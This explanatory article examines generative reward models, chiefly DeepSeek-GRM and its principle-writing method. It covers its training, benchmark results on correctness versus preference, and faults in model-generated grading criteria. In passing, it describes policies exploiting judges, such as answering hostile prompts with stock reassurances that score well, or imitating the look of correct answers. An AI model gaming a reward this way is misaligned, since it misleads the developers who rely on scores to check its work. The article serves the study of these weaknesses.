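# Generative Reward Models on Complex Reasoning Tasks: Where Judging by Principles Fails

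## How a generative reward model judges by principles

A reward model scores the answers of a language model. Developers use the scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, a language model (called the *policy*) writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to one question and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In both cases, the score replaces a check that people would otherwise make by hand. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that the ultimate test of a reward model is whether training on its scores produces a good language model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the setting in which reward models first became common.)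 That test requires a full training run, so researchers mostly use tests that need less computation.

Verifiable tasks need no reward model, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with a known result or run tests on code. Essays, advice and open-ended research questions can't be checked this way. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers instead use learned reward models and language models that act as judges, whose scores are still proxies for what the developers want. The policy learns whatever raises these scores, so a systematic error in the judge can become a consistent pattern in the policy's outputs.

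A generative reward model is a language model that writes a judgment of an answer before giving it a score. Many first write principles, which are criteria for a good answer to the question, and then assess the answer against them. This suits matters of preference, where a good answer is roughly one that meets sensible criteria. Mathematics, code and expert questions are harder to judge this way because a fluent answer can meet every obvious criterion and still be wrong.

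### Kinds of reward model

The older design is the scalar reward model, which reads a question and an answer and outputs a number without any explanation. Developers typically train one on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores into a probability that the first answer is the better one:

P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))

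Training then widens the gap S₁ − S₂ whenever the first answer is the one people preferred.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models by what they output. A scalar model outputs a score S. A semi-scalar model writes a critique C and outputs a number through a separate numerical component. A generative model outputs only the critique, and a simple program extracts the score from the text. Unlike a scalar model, which returns the same number every time for the same input, a generative model can write a different critique each time, so a developer can collect several judgments and combine them. However, writing a critique takes far longer than computing one number with a model of the same size.

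Much of the evidence about generative reward models comes from research on "LLM judges", language models that compare or grade other models' output. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note in *JudgeBench* that such a judge amounts to a generative reward model, since developers can train a policy on its preferences.

Suppose two solutions count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6. The first adds the 25 multiples of 4 and the 16 multiples of 6, then subtracts the 8 multiples of 12, which were counted twice, and gets the correct answer, 33. The second follows the same steps but subtracts the 4 multiples of 24 instead, because 4 × 6 = 24, and gets 37. This is wrong because 12 is also divisible by both 4 and 6, but the solution uses the right method, shows its work and ends in a clear result.

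A pointwise judge gives each solution its own score, such as 9 for the 33 solution and 3 for the 37 solution. A pairwise judge only picks the better of two solutions. Pairwise judging suits data in which people chose between two answers, but it cannot grade a single answer and needs an extra procedure to compare more than two. It also doesn't show when both answers are bad, because it still picks one as the winner. Liu and colleagues chose pointwise scoring for its flexibility. However, their judge reads all the candidate answers together before scoring them, so an answer's score may depend on the others in the group.

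The judge may also see a reference answer. If the prompt states that the correct count is 33, the judge can reject the solution that gives 37 by comparing final results. Without the reference, it has to work out the overlap itself. When Liu and colleagues supplied references on verifiable tasks, their judge's accuracy passed 90%, far above its level without them. But reference answers exist mainly for problems somebody has already solved, and a string comparison could check an answer as simple as 33 without a judge.

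### From a fixed constitution to principles for each query

Steering a model by written principles goes back to Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles by hand. For each comparison, a "feedback model" received a conversation, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random. Under a typical principle, the model judged which reply was less harmful and which one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers used the probabilities that the model assigned to (A) and (B) as the label for that pair.

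They produced 182,831 comparisons in this way, added 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, and trained a preference model on the mixture. This scalar reward model supplied the reward when they trained the assistant, so the policy received only a numerical score, although the principles had shaped the labels behind it.

In a separate stage of the method, a model criticised its own replies under a principle and then rewrote them. When the researchers read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model, they found that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The rewritten replies were still generally less harmful. A poor critique can make a reply less harmful because nearly any pressure towards caution helps, whereas a critique of the 37 solution helps only if it finds the error. The researchers also found that too much training on the preference model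 led the policy to answer most hostile prompts with stock reassurances that scored well, such as telling the user that they are valued.

Bai and colleagues described their principles as ad hoc, and other researchers soon tried to make criteria more systematic. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. They use the term rubrics for structured sets of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. They trace a path from Constitutional AI and evaluation schemes with fixed dimensions to criteria that adapt to the task, and finally to criteria that models generate themselves. They also distinguish analytic rubrics, which grade several qualities on a scale, from atomic ones, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions. For the counting problem, an analytic criterion might be "soundness of the method, from 1 to 10", and an atomic one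 might be "the solution subtracts the multiples of 12". The atomic criterion is much easier to apply, but whoever writes it must already know that the overlap consists of the multiples of 12.

Letting the judge write its own principles is useful mainly because a fixed set can't cover every question. Sixteen rules about harm don't help a judge assess a JavaScript function, and nobody can write a constitution for every possible question. Before building their method, Liu and colleagues tested in a small experiment whether self-written principles helped. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write principles and then score answers, four times for each item, and kept the principles that led to the correct verdict. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time with no principles, 75.9% with its own unfiltered principles and 77.8% with the filtered ones. On instruction-following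 items, the three figures were 56.0%, 55.6% and 57.5%. A weaker model, Google's Gemma-2-27B, gained more on the chat items, rising from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and 68.0% with the filtered set.

Liu and colleagues concluded that good principles help and that a model does not reliably produce them unprompted. That seems fair, though the filtered figures probably overstate the benefit of the principles somewhat, because the filter used the known verdicts. Even with that advantage, GPT-4o gained less than two points.

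### Judging with Self-Principled Critique Tuning

Liu and colleagues' answer was Self-Principled Critique Tuning, a training method that teaches one model both to write principles and to apply them. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, published the method in April 2025 together with a family of judges called DeepSeek-GRM. The main version has 27 billion parameters and was trained from Gemma-2-27B.

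Write x for the question, y₁ to yₙ for the candidate answers and p₁ to pₘ for the principles. The judge then works in three steps:

1. It samples principles from the question and the answers: (p₁, …, pₘ) ~ p(x, y₁, …, yₙ).
2. It samples a critique, now with the principles in view: C ~ r(x, y₁, …, yₙ, p₁, …, pₘ).
3. A program extracts one score per answer from the critique: (S₁, …, Sₙ) = f(C), where each score is a whole number from 1 to 10.

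The sign ~ means the output is sampled at random, so a second run can produce different principles and scores. The functions p and r are the same neural network, which in practice generates the principles, critique and scores as one continuous text. Because the model reads the answers before it writes the principles, the principles can depend on what the answers contain.

The prompt lists four general criteria (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail, relevance) and describes each score band. The judge then adds criteria specific to the question, with weights. Correctness is not a separate general criterion but part of usefulness, where an answer that has factual errors but is right in its overall direction is given as an example of 6 to 8 points. That grade is sensible for travel advice, but the 37 solution would earn roughly the same grade, if the judge noticed the error at all.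 For training on single answers, Liu and colleagues used a different prompt that lists accuracy and requires a verdict of 0 or 1.

For the counting problem, the judge might write these principles: correctness of the count (40%), proper handling of numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 (30%), clear steps (20%), and a stated final result (10%). The list is reasonable. The 37 solution meets the last two principles and appears to meet the second, since it does subtract an overlap. A correct judgment depends on the critique noting that 12 is divisible by both numbers, but no step in the procedure makes the judge work this out. The judge may write "correctly applies inclusion–exclusion" without checking the overlap.

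The same thing happens with code in a case that Liu and colleagues print in full. The task is to write a JavaScript function for a number sequence, and the question gives the first few values as 1, 3, 2, 8. One program is correct, while the other adds a stray term and returns 11 instead of 8. In a first run, DeepSeek-GRM wrote four reasonable criteria and put a weight of 40% on correct calculation. In its critique, it found the real error in the faulty program and an imaginary one in the correct program, and it gave each program 8 points. The weights played no visible part. The judge went back to the four general criteria, graded each program 8, 7, 8 and 9 on them, and gave each an overall score of 8.

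In two further runs, with the programs in reverse order, the critique recognised the correct program as correct. The scores were 9 against 5, and 10 against 7. Liu and colleagues combine such runs by adding up the scores. If S(i, j) is the score of answer i in run j, then after k runs

S*(i) = S(i, 1) + S(i, 2) + … + S(i, k).

The correct program wins 27 to 20. The faulty one still averages almost 7 out of 10, although it fails on an example in the question.

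Adding up the scores from all runs gives a careless judgment the same weight as a careful one. To address this, the method includes an optional meta reward model, a scalar model that reads the principles and critique of each run and scores the run. Only the best-scoring runs (by default, half of them) go into the sum. In the JavaScript case, the meta reward model gave −15.8 to the first run, which contained the imaginary error, and 1.3 and 1.7 to the other two.

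### Training the judge

Training has two stages. The first, rejective fine-tuning, teaches the model the format. Liu and colleagues took questions whose answers were already ranked and had DeepSeek-V2.5 write principles, critiques and scores for each question three times. A judgment counted as right only if the best answer received a strictly higher score than all the others. They discarded the wrong judgments, along with any question on which all three judgments were right, since these questions were too easy to teach anything. They then trained the 27-billion-parameter model to imitate the roughly 186,000 remaining examples, alongside more than a million examples of general instructions.

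Some questions were so hard that the model rarely judged them correctly in three attempts. For these, Liu and colleagues used hinted sampling, in which they told the model in the prompt which answer was best and let it write a judgment that led there. This fills gaps in the data, but a model that knows from the start that the 33 solution is better can praise it and fault the other one without looking at the number 12. Liu and colleagues observed such shortcuts in some hinted critiques, especially on reasoning tasks, and gave this as a reason for the second stage.

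That stage is reinforcement learning, with about 237,000 items. The judge now writes its own principles and critiques without a hint, and receives a reward according to a simple rule:

- **+1** if the best answer gets a strictly higher score than every other answer;
- **−1** in all other cases, ties included.

For a single answer, the reward is +1 if the judge's verdict of 0 or 1 matches the truth. The algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same item. For each item the judge writes a group of four judgments. Each judgment then has an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

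A = (reward − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The algorithm makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all four judgments earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that item. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the format intact. When Liu and colleagues set this penalty too low, the judge collapsed on some categories of question.

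Suppose the judge writes the following four judgments on the counting problem.

| Content of the critique | Score, 33 solution | Score, 37 solution | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6, so 37 is wrong | 9 | 3 | +1 |
| Finds no error in either, prefers the layout of the 33 solution | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| Finds no error in either, has no preference | 8 | 8 | −1 |
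| Accepts 24 as the overlap, faults the 33 solution for using 12 | 4 | 9 | −1 |

The average reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages equal the rewards. Training reinforces the judgment based on the error and the judgment based on the layout equally, because the reward depends only on the final ranking. The reward is the same whether or not the critique is sound, and whether the scores are 9 and 3 or 9 and 8.

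GRPO gives every word of a judgment the same advantage, so when the final ranking is right, a false sentence such as "both solutions count the overlap correctly" becomes more likely along with the rest of the text. With two answers, a judge that picks at random and avoids ties receives +1 half the time, so critiques that are right by luck may be common. Over many items, training should still favor sound reasoning because it receives +1 more often, but only where the judge already produces sound critiques with some frequency. Where the judge seldom finds the error, the most useful thing it can learn may be a superficial cue that correlates with correctness, such as a tidier layout.

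The meta reward model has the same gap because its training labels come from the same ranking rule. The judgment that preferred the layout would count as a good example for it too.

### Measuring a judge

Two rates describe how a judge handles answers one at a time:

- true positive rate = correct answers that the judge accepts / all correct answers;
- true negative rate = wrong answers that the judge rejects / all wrong answers.

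A judge that scores solutions from 1 to 10 needs a cut-off to accept or reject them. With a cut-off at 6, the judge in the table accepts the correct solution, 33, in three of its four judgments, a true positive rate of 75%. It rejects the wrong solution, 37, in one of four, a true negative rate of 25%. Both rates are needed because a judge that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 100% and looks accurate on any collection in which most answers are correct. For training, the true negative rate often matters more, because the policy learns to repeat wrong answers that the judge accepts.

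Most benchmarks instead report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the better answer. High pairwise accuracy can hide a low true negative rate. A judge that always scored the right solution 9 and the wrong one 8 would have perfect pairwise accuracy, but with a cut-off of 6 it would reject none of the wrong solutions.

Three benchmarks come up again and again.

- *RewardBench* (2024) measures whether a reward model prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one on prompts about chat, reasoning and safety.
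- PPE Correctness, one half of the Preference Proxy Evaluations by Frick and colleagues, measures whether a judge prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one from the same model, on general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, code and instruction following.
- JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues, measures whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one in 350 hard pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

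PPE Correctness and JudgeBench both take the two answers in a pair from the same model, because answers from different models differ in style and a judge could often guess which came from the stronger model without checking anything. RewardBench is the least informative of the three about hard problems. Frick and colleagues found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores had come to correlate with worse results after training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that models score about 20 points lower on average on this harder successor than on RewardBench. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still describes RewardBench 2, PPE and JudgeBench as test sets for reward models.

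Guessing between two answers scores 50% on average, so an accuracy of 60% is only 10 points above chance. On JudgeBench, a judge that ignores the quality of the answers can score well below 50%, because Tan and colleagues show each pair to an LLM judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that flips a coin each time would score about 25%, one that always picks the first answer would score zero, and one that consistently follows some irrelevant feature of the text would score about 50%.

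## Where DeepSeek-GRM fell short on tasks with correct answers

Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-GRM-27B with four reward models of other designs. They trained these from the same base model, Gemma-2-27B, on whatever part of the data each design could use. DeepSeek-GRM had the highest average score across four benchmarks, 69.9%, but came fourth of the five models on PPE Correctness. There it chose the correct answer in 59.8% of pairs, compared with 66.7% for a scalar reward model called DeepSeek-BTRM-27B and 50% expected by chance.

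The other three scores track how each model gives its verdict. A pairwise generative judge scored 58.8%, a semi-scalar model called CLoud scored 62.4%, and a scalar model that reads both answers and outputs one number for the comparison scored 64.8%. The two models that give their verdict in words scored lowest, and it made little difference whether they graded each answer or only picked a winner.

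The five models didn't all train on the same data. The scalar models learned from the comparisons in the reinforcement learning data. The generative judges also learned from more than a million general instruction examples and from critiques by DeepSeek-V2.5, a much larger model. This extra material should have helped the generative judges, so it can't easily explain why they did worse.

### Results by subject

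PPE Correctness averages five sets of pairs, each based on an existing test. The last column gives DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy when the prompt also contained a reference answer.

| Subset | Task | DeepSeek-GRM | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 64.8% | 68.8% | 98.2% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 68.8% | 73.2% | 97.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.6% | 56.8% | 99.8% |
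| MBPP-Plus | Short Python programs | 50.1% | 68.8% | 86.6% |
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check | 59.8% | 66.0% | 75.9% |
| Average | | 59.8% | 66.7% | 91.6% |

Code accounts for more than half of the gap. On MBPP-Plus, DeepSeek-GRM performs no better than chance, and the scalar model is almost 19 points ahead. Without code, DeepSeek-GRM averages 62.3% and the scalar model 66.2%. On GPQA both models are close to guessing, so a developer who needs a judge for graduate-level science gains almost nothing by switching to the scalar model.

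Tied scores are unlikely to be the main reason for DeepSeek-GRM's result on code. They could produce a similar result, because DeepSeek-GRM may give both programs an 8 if it misses an error. Liu and colleagues break ties at random, so each tie counts as right half the time, which pulls the average towards 50%. But the pairwise judge can't output a tie, and it scored 50.2% on the same pairs. When the generative judges do pick one program over the other, their choice seems unrelated to which one works.

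The generative model did better on ReaLMistake, a benchmark for detecting errors in single answers. The measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sound answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen flawed one. DeepSeek-GRM reached 72.2% and the scalar model 69.3%. The lead is small, and the training data may explain it, since only the generative model trained on single answers marked right or wrong.

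### Harmlessness and other preferences

On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the order is reversed, with DeepSeek-GRM scoring 69.0% and the scalar model 57.9%. The detailed results don't support the simple conclusion that generative models are better at judging preferences and scalar models at judging facts, although the overall scores on RMB and PPE Correctness suggest it.

RMB has four parts. In two, the judge picks the better of two answers, and in the other two it picks the best of a larger group.

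| Part of RMB | DeepSeek-GRM | Scalar model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, two answers | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| Helpfulness, larger group | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Harmlessness, two answers | 76.1% | 51.0% |
| Harmlessness, larger group | 57.0% | 33.6% |

The scalar model is slightly better on helpfulness, so DeepSeek-GRM's whole lead comes from harmlessness. DeepSeek-GRM also leads on RewardBench's safety questions, by 88.0% to 75.7%. The scalar model leads by 68.3% to 64.7% on PPE Preference, which consists of ordinary users' votes between two answers. This 3.6-point lead is about as large as its lead on the non-code parts of PPE Correctness.

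In these results, the generative judge is much better than the scalar model at recognising harm, much worse at judging code and somewhat worse at most other things, so they don't show that it handles preferences well in general. Its strength on harm doesn't seem to depend on the principles, because without them it still scores 67.1% on RMB, nine points above the scalar model. That strength more likely comes from what the language model had already learned about dangerous requests, which the judge can state in a critique but a scalar model has to learn from comparisons.

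### What a reference answer changes

When Liu and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. The judge can evidently find the final result in a long answer, compare it with another result and lower the score for a mismatch, even when it writes principles first and scores from 1 to 10. Without that answer in the prompt, it fails mostly because it can't identify the correct result.

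The comparison doesn't show why the judge lacks that knowledge. The judge may be unable to solve the problem, it may be able to solve it but not try, or it may work through the solution and miss the error. In the counting problem from the previous section, a judge that only compares final results would also accept a solution that reached 33 through two mistakes that cancel out.

On GPQA, the clearest example, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 99.8% when the judge had the reference answer. The graduate-level science questions are multiple choice, so the judge only needed to check which option each response chose, which doesn't require expertise in the science.

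Even with the reference, accuracy is lower on tasks where comparing final results isn't enough. Two correct programs can look different, and accuracy on code reaches only 86.6%. In IFEval, many answers can satisfy an instruction such as a word limit, so the reference doesn't help much in checking whether another answer complies. The judge still has to count the words, and about a quarter of its IFEval verdicts are still wrong.

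### What the principles contribute

In another test, Liu and colleagues removed the step in which the judge writes its principles.

| Benchmark | With principles | Without principles | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 82.0% | 4.0 |
| PPE Preference | 64.7% | 62.8% | 1.9 |
| PPE Correctness | 59.8% | 58.2% | 1.6 |
| RMB | 69.0% | 67.1% | 1.9 |

Without principles, DeepSeek-GRM loses 4.0 points on RewardBench and 1.6 on PPE Correctness. This difference is weak evidence that principles help less when answers are simply right or wrong, because the losses on PPE Preference and RMB are almost as small as the one on PPE Correctness. The loss on PPE Correctness is also larger as a share of the model's margin above chance, at a sixth of 9.8 points compared with a ninth of 36 points on RewardBench.

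In this test, writing principles only modestly narrowed the judge's gap to the scalar model on PPE Correctness, from 8.5 points to 6.9. The test doesn't separate the effect of the principles' content from the benefit of writing more text before the verdict, or show how much the judge would gain from better principles.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the principles that DeepSeek-GRM had written. GPT-4o then scored 58.3% on instruction following and 78.1% on difficult chat comparisons, slightly higher than with its own filtered principles. Training had therefore taught DeepSeek-GRM to write principles that another model could use, but even these added only about two points.

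General instruction data mattered far more. Liu and colleagues trained a version of the judge on critiques alone, without the roughly one million examples of ordinary questions and tasks. It scored 51.5% on PPE Correctness, compared with 59.6% for the version that went through the full first stage of training. This loss of 8.1 points was larger than the losses on the other three benchmarks, which ranged from 3.8 to 5.4. The omitted examples teach a model to answer questions, which suggests that judging correctness depends heavily on general competence. The model trained without them may also have failed in more basic ways, such as misreading its instructions.

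Training specifically for judging helped less. The reinforcement learning stage raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 79.2% to 83.8% and lengthened its critiques more on these questions than on any others. But it raised the score only from 59.6% to 59.8% on PPE Correctness, which tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a wrong one by the same model.

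### A sample of the errors

To see what goes wrong in individual cases, Liu and colleagues drew ten wrong verdicts at random from each benchmark and sorted them by hand into four classes:

- an incorrect critique;
- badly balanced weights;
- an unsuitable principle;
- a benchmark label that the human annotator disagreed with.

Incorrect critiques account for seven of the ten errors on PPE Correctness, compared with four on RewardBench and five each on PPE Preference and RMB. The principles were correct in most cases. The critiques failed when an answer was too complex, or when the judge had to count, match patterns, or use expert knowledge it lacked. Sometimes the weights led to the wrong result.

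Ten errors per benchmark is a very small sample. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 40% and 89%, so the differences between benchmarks could be due to chance. The disputed labels also mean that some of the judge's "errors" may be mistakes in the benchmark. A correct principle, such as "correctness of the count" in the counting problem, is of little use to a judge that can't find the error.

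Liu and colleagues print in full one failure that shows several of these problems together. A user asked a chatbot for five promising cryptocurrencies with real-time prices, received a table and complained that the prices were wrong. In the first candidate reply, the chatbot says it has no access to live data and explains how to look up prices. In the second, it apologises and lists "updated" prices, such as $0.63 for Tezos instead of $0.70.

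DeepSeek-GRM wrote six principles and gave the largest weight, 30%, to the accuracy of the real-time prices. In its critique, it said the second reply did well on accuracy, although it could not check any of the prices. It scored the first reply 7 and the second 5. The benchmark labels the second reply as better, so this counts as an error. Liu and colleagues attribute the error to the model's inability to check real-time data.

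The label is doubtful. Nothing in the conversation suggests that the chatbot had live prices, and if it didn't, it made up the numbers in the second reply. In that case the first reply was better, and the judge was right to prefer it despite a false statement in its critique.

The scores don't follow from the judge's weights either. According to the judge, the second reply did well on price accuracy and on updating the table, which together carry 45% of the weight, while the first did well on guidance and clarity, which carry 35%. Both replies met the remaining principles. If the marks for doing well and doing badly are the same across principles, the second reply should have scored higher.

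DeepSeek gives a similar warning in the model card (the documentation released with a model) for DeepSeek-GRM-16B, a smaller version of the judge. DeepSeek tells users to expect worse performance on questions that need extensive reasoning or depend heavily on outside facts. It suggests a rule-based verifier as a remedy, but a verifier needs a known result or a set of tests. The remedy is therefore unavailable for the use DeepSeek recommends for the judge, which is reinforcement learning on tasks that can't be verified. Many of those tasks also need reasoning and factual knowledge.

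### Whether scalar models check correctness

Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models may do better on verifiable tasks because they "capture hidden features" of reasoning questions and answers, while generative models need stronger reasoning to examine an answer thoroughly. "Hidden features" could mean that a scalar model detects a wrong step without having to explain the error. It could also mean that the model has learned traits that wrong answers tend to share, such as being unusually long or ending without a clear result.

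CLoud's results give some support to the idea that scalar models detect something that critiques miss. CLoud scores answers numerically, as a scalar model does, but it first takes a written critique as input. It reached 59.0% on code, while the scalar model, which had no critique, reached 68.8%. The critique seems to have made the score worse, as one would expect if it often describes a faulty program as correct. However, Liu and colleagues could not filter CLoud's critiques by whether they led to the right verdict, as they had for DeepSeek-GRM, so CLoud's critiques may have been poorer.

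Even if the scalar model picks up an extra signal, that signal may not be correctness. Both answers in a PPE Correctness pair come from the same model, but that model may write differently when it struggles, and a scalar model could learn to recognise this. The weak result on GPQA doesn't show which signal the scalar model uses, because a model that judges by appearance would fail there if wrong answers looked as confident as right ones, and a model that checks answers would fail if it didn't know the science.

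Scalar models do not have this advantage in general. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has 340 billion parameters, scores 60.8% on PPE Correctness, only a point above DeepSeek-GRM. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model from the same Gemma family as DeepSeek-GRM, scores 56.6%. These results suggest that producing a number directly is not enough to detect errors.

The training data is a more likely explanation. For DeepSeek's models, Liu and colleagues sampled solutions to problems from the MATH training set and used a program to label each one right or wrong by its final answer. A scalar model trained on these labels learns anything that separates right solutions from wrong ones, which can include errors in reasoning as well as differences in wording or layout that happen to go with them.

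Liu and colleagues also warn that scalar models can be biased or exploited, but their example is weak. The scalar model scored two reviews for a neuroscience exam, giving 0.47 to the first and 0.32 to the second, although the label favored the second. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference gives the first only a 54% probability of being better, so the model was close to undecided. The example also concerns the quality of analogies rather than a right or wrong answer.

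A direct test would change the correctness of an answer and leave its appearance alone. In the counting problem, one could replace the 8 common multiples in the correct solution with 4 and the result 33 with 37, and keep every other word. A model that checks the reasoning should give the new version a much lower score, while a model that goes by appearance should score both versions about the same. Both kinds of model could achieve high accuracy on ordinary pairs, so such accuracy can't replace this test. The difference matters for training because a policy can learn to imitate the look of a correct answer without getting more answers right.

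### Newer judges

Gemma-2-27B dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at mathematics and code. However, a larger base model alone did not close the gap in 2025. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of DeepSeek-GRM from DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It scored 86.6% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, below the 27-billion-parameter scalar model's 89.8%. But this version had less training as a judge, because the researchers lacked the resources to train it with reinforcement learning.

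More recent results are hard to compare with these because *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a single score for all of PPE, combining pairs that have a correct answer with users' votes. On this measure, Google's Gemini-3-Flash scores 76.4%, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 69.0% and DeepSeek-GRM-16B scores 59.1%. For a rough comparison, the two halves of PPE average 62.3% for DeepSeek-GRM-27B and 67.5% for the 2025 scalar model.

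DeepSeek-V3.2 is therefore roughly level with the old scalar model, while Gemini-3-Flash is well ahead of it. Users' votes are hard to predict, and both GPT-4o and the 2025 scalar model agreed with only 67% to 68% of them. Gemini-3-Flash probably does about as well on the votes, which would put its accuracy on questions with a correct answer above its 76.4% average.

Smaller judges with special training have improved less. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the items of several benchmarks into matters of preference and matters of correctness. On the PPE items in the correctness group, DeepSeek-GRM-16B scores 56.8%. FARE-8B, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on 2.5 million examples, scores 63.3%. An ordinary generative judge of the same size, trained by Zhang and colleagues, scores 63.4% after reinforcement learning. Because of the new sorting, these scores aren't strictly comparable with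 the 2025 scalar model's 66.7%, but there is no sign that small generative judges have overtaken it.

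## Errors in the generated criteria

A judge that generates its own principles sets the criteria for its critique before it checks anything. Liu and colleagues sorted a small sample of DeepSeek-GRM's errors by hand and found that the principles were mostly sound. Other judges generate worse criteria, partly because many of them work from the question alone.

### Four faults

In the counting problem, the correct solution gives 33, and the wrong one gives 37 because it subtracts the multiples of 24 instead of the multiples of 12. Criteria for this problem can fail in four ways:

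- The decisive criterion is missing. A list might ask for a systematic method, an explanation of each step and a clear result, but not ask which numbers the first step counts twice. The better-presented solution then wins, whichever it is.
- A criterion is false. "Subtracts the multiples of 24, because 4 × 6 = 24" is specific and easy to check, and a judge that applies it faithfully will reject the correct solution.
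- The criteria don't tell the answers apart. "Subtracts an overlap" is relevant, but both solutions do so and both get the point.
- A criterion restates the question. "The final count is correct" is what matters most, but the judge has to solve the problem to apply it, so the criterion gives no help.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, define a quantity that makes these differences more precise. Let Y be +1 if the first of two answers is better and −1 if the second is, and let Ŷₖ be the verdict that criterion k gives on its own. The edge of the criterion is the number μₖ for which

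E[Ŷₖ | Y = +1] = μₖ and E[Ŷₖ | Y = −1] = −μₖ.

A criterion's edge is the share of pairs in which it favors the better answer minus the share in which it favors the worse one. A criterion that favors the better answer in 70% of pairs and the worse one in 30% has an edge of 0.4. Shen and colleagues' analysis assumes that every criterion has a positive edge, but a false criterion has a negative edge, and one that both answers meet has an edge of zero. The edge of a criterion such as "the final count is correct" depends on how well the judge can solve the problem without help. A missing criterion can't be detected from the edges of the others.

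Published lists of rubric faults include similar problems. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), on medical benchmarks, lists "missing criteria", criteria that embed incorrect assumptions, and "low signal", where a rubric gives nearly equal scores to answers of different quality. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine faults, including "ungrounded verification", which seems to cover criteria such as "the final count is correct".

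Aich and colleagues also tested whether a language model can spot such faults. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts, introduced eight known types of fault into copies of them, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each rubric or say that there was none. It was right in 56.7% of 540 cases, compared with about 11% for guessing. But it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification. Asking a judge to review its own criteria first is therefore unlikely to be a reliable safeguard.

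### Filtering principles by their verdicts

In the pilot experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o's own principles helped it only after the researchers had kept those that led to the known correct verdict. This shows that better principles exist, but the same method can't find them for a new pair of answers, because the correct verdict isn't known.

The filter also checks only the verdict, so even useless principles would often pass. GPT-4o had four attempts at each item, and a judge that picks between two answers at random has a 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%, chance of being right at least once.

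*CDRRM* (2026) moves the filter into training, where labels are available. A model compares the preferred and rejected answers in a labelled pair and writes criteria that explain the difference. It then judges the pair using these criteria, and the developers keep them only if the verdict matches the label. They use the remaining criteria to train a separate rubric generator, which can write criteria for questions without labels.

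Such a generator can learn which kinds of criteria tend to separate good answers from bad ones. For a counting problem, it might learn to include a criterion about which elements the two sets share. But it can't learn from old labels that the common multiples of 4 and 6 are the multiples of 12. It has to work out facts like this for each new problem.

### Model-written and human-written criteria

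*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) measures how much better a judge does when people write the criteria. The researchers selected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing benchmarks, covering chat, instruction following, STEM, code and safety. They kept a pair if the instruction was complex, if the worse answer looked better (for example, because it was at least 1.5 times as long), or if model judges made several reasoning errors about it.

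For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into a single rubric of 2 to 10 items. Each judge then compared the answers without a rubric, using a rubric it had written from the instruction, and using the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
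| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Two judges score well below 50% without a rubric, probably because many of the worse answers look better. Every judge does better with its own rubric, but the gain is only 1.6 to 6.5 points for all except DeepSeek-V3.2. The human rubric adds another 22 to 28 points. With just two randomly drawn human criteria per question, Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4%, compared with 58.0% using its own full list.

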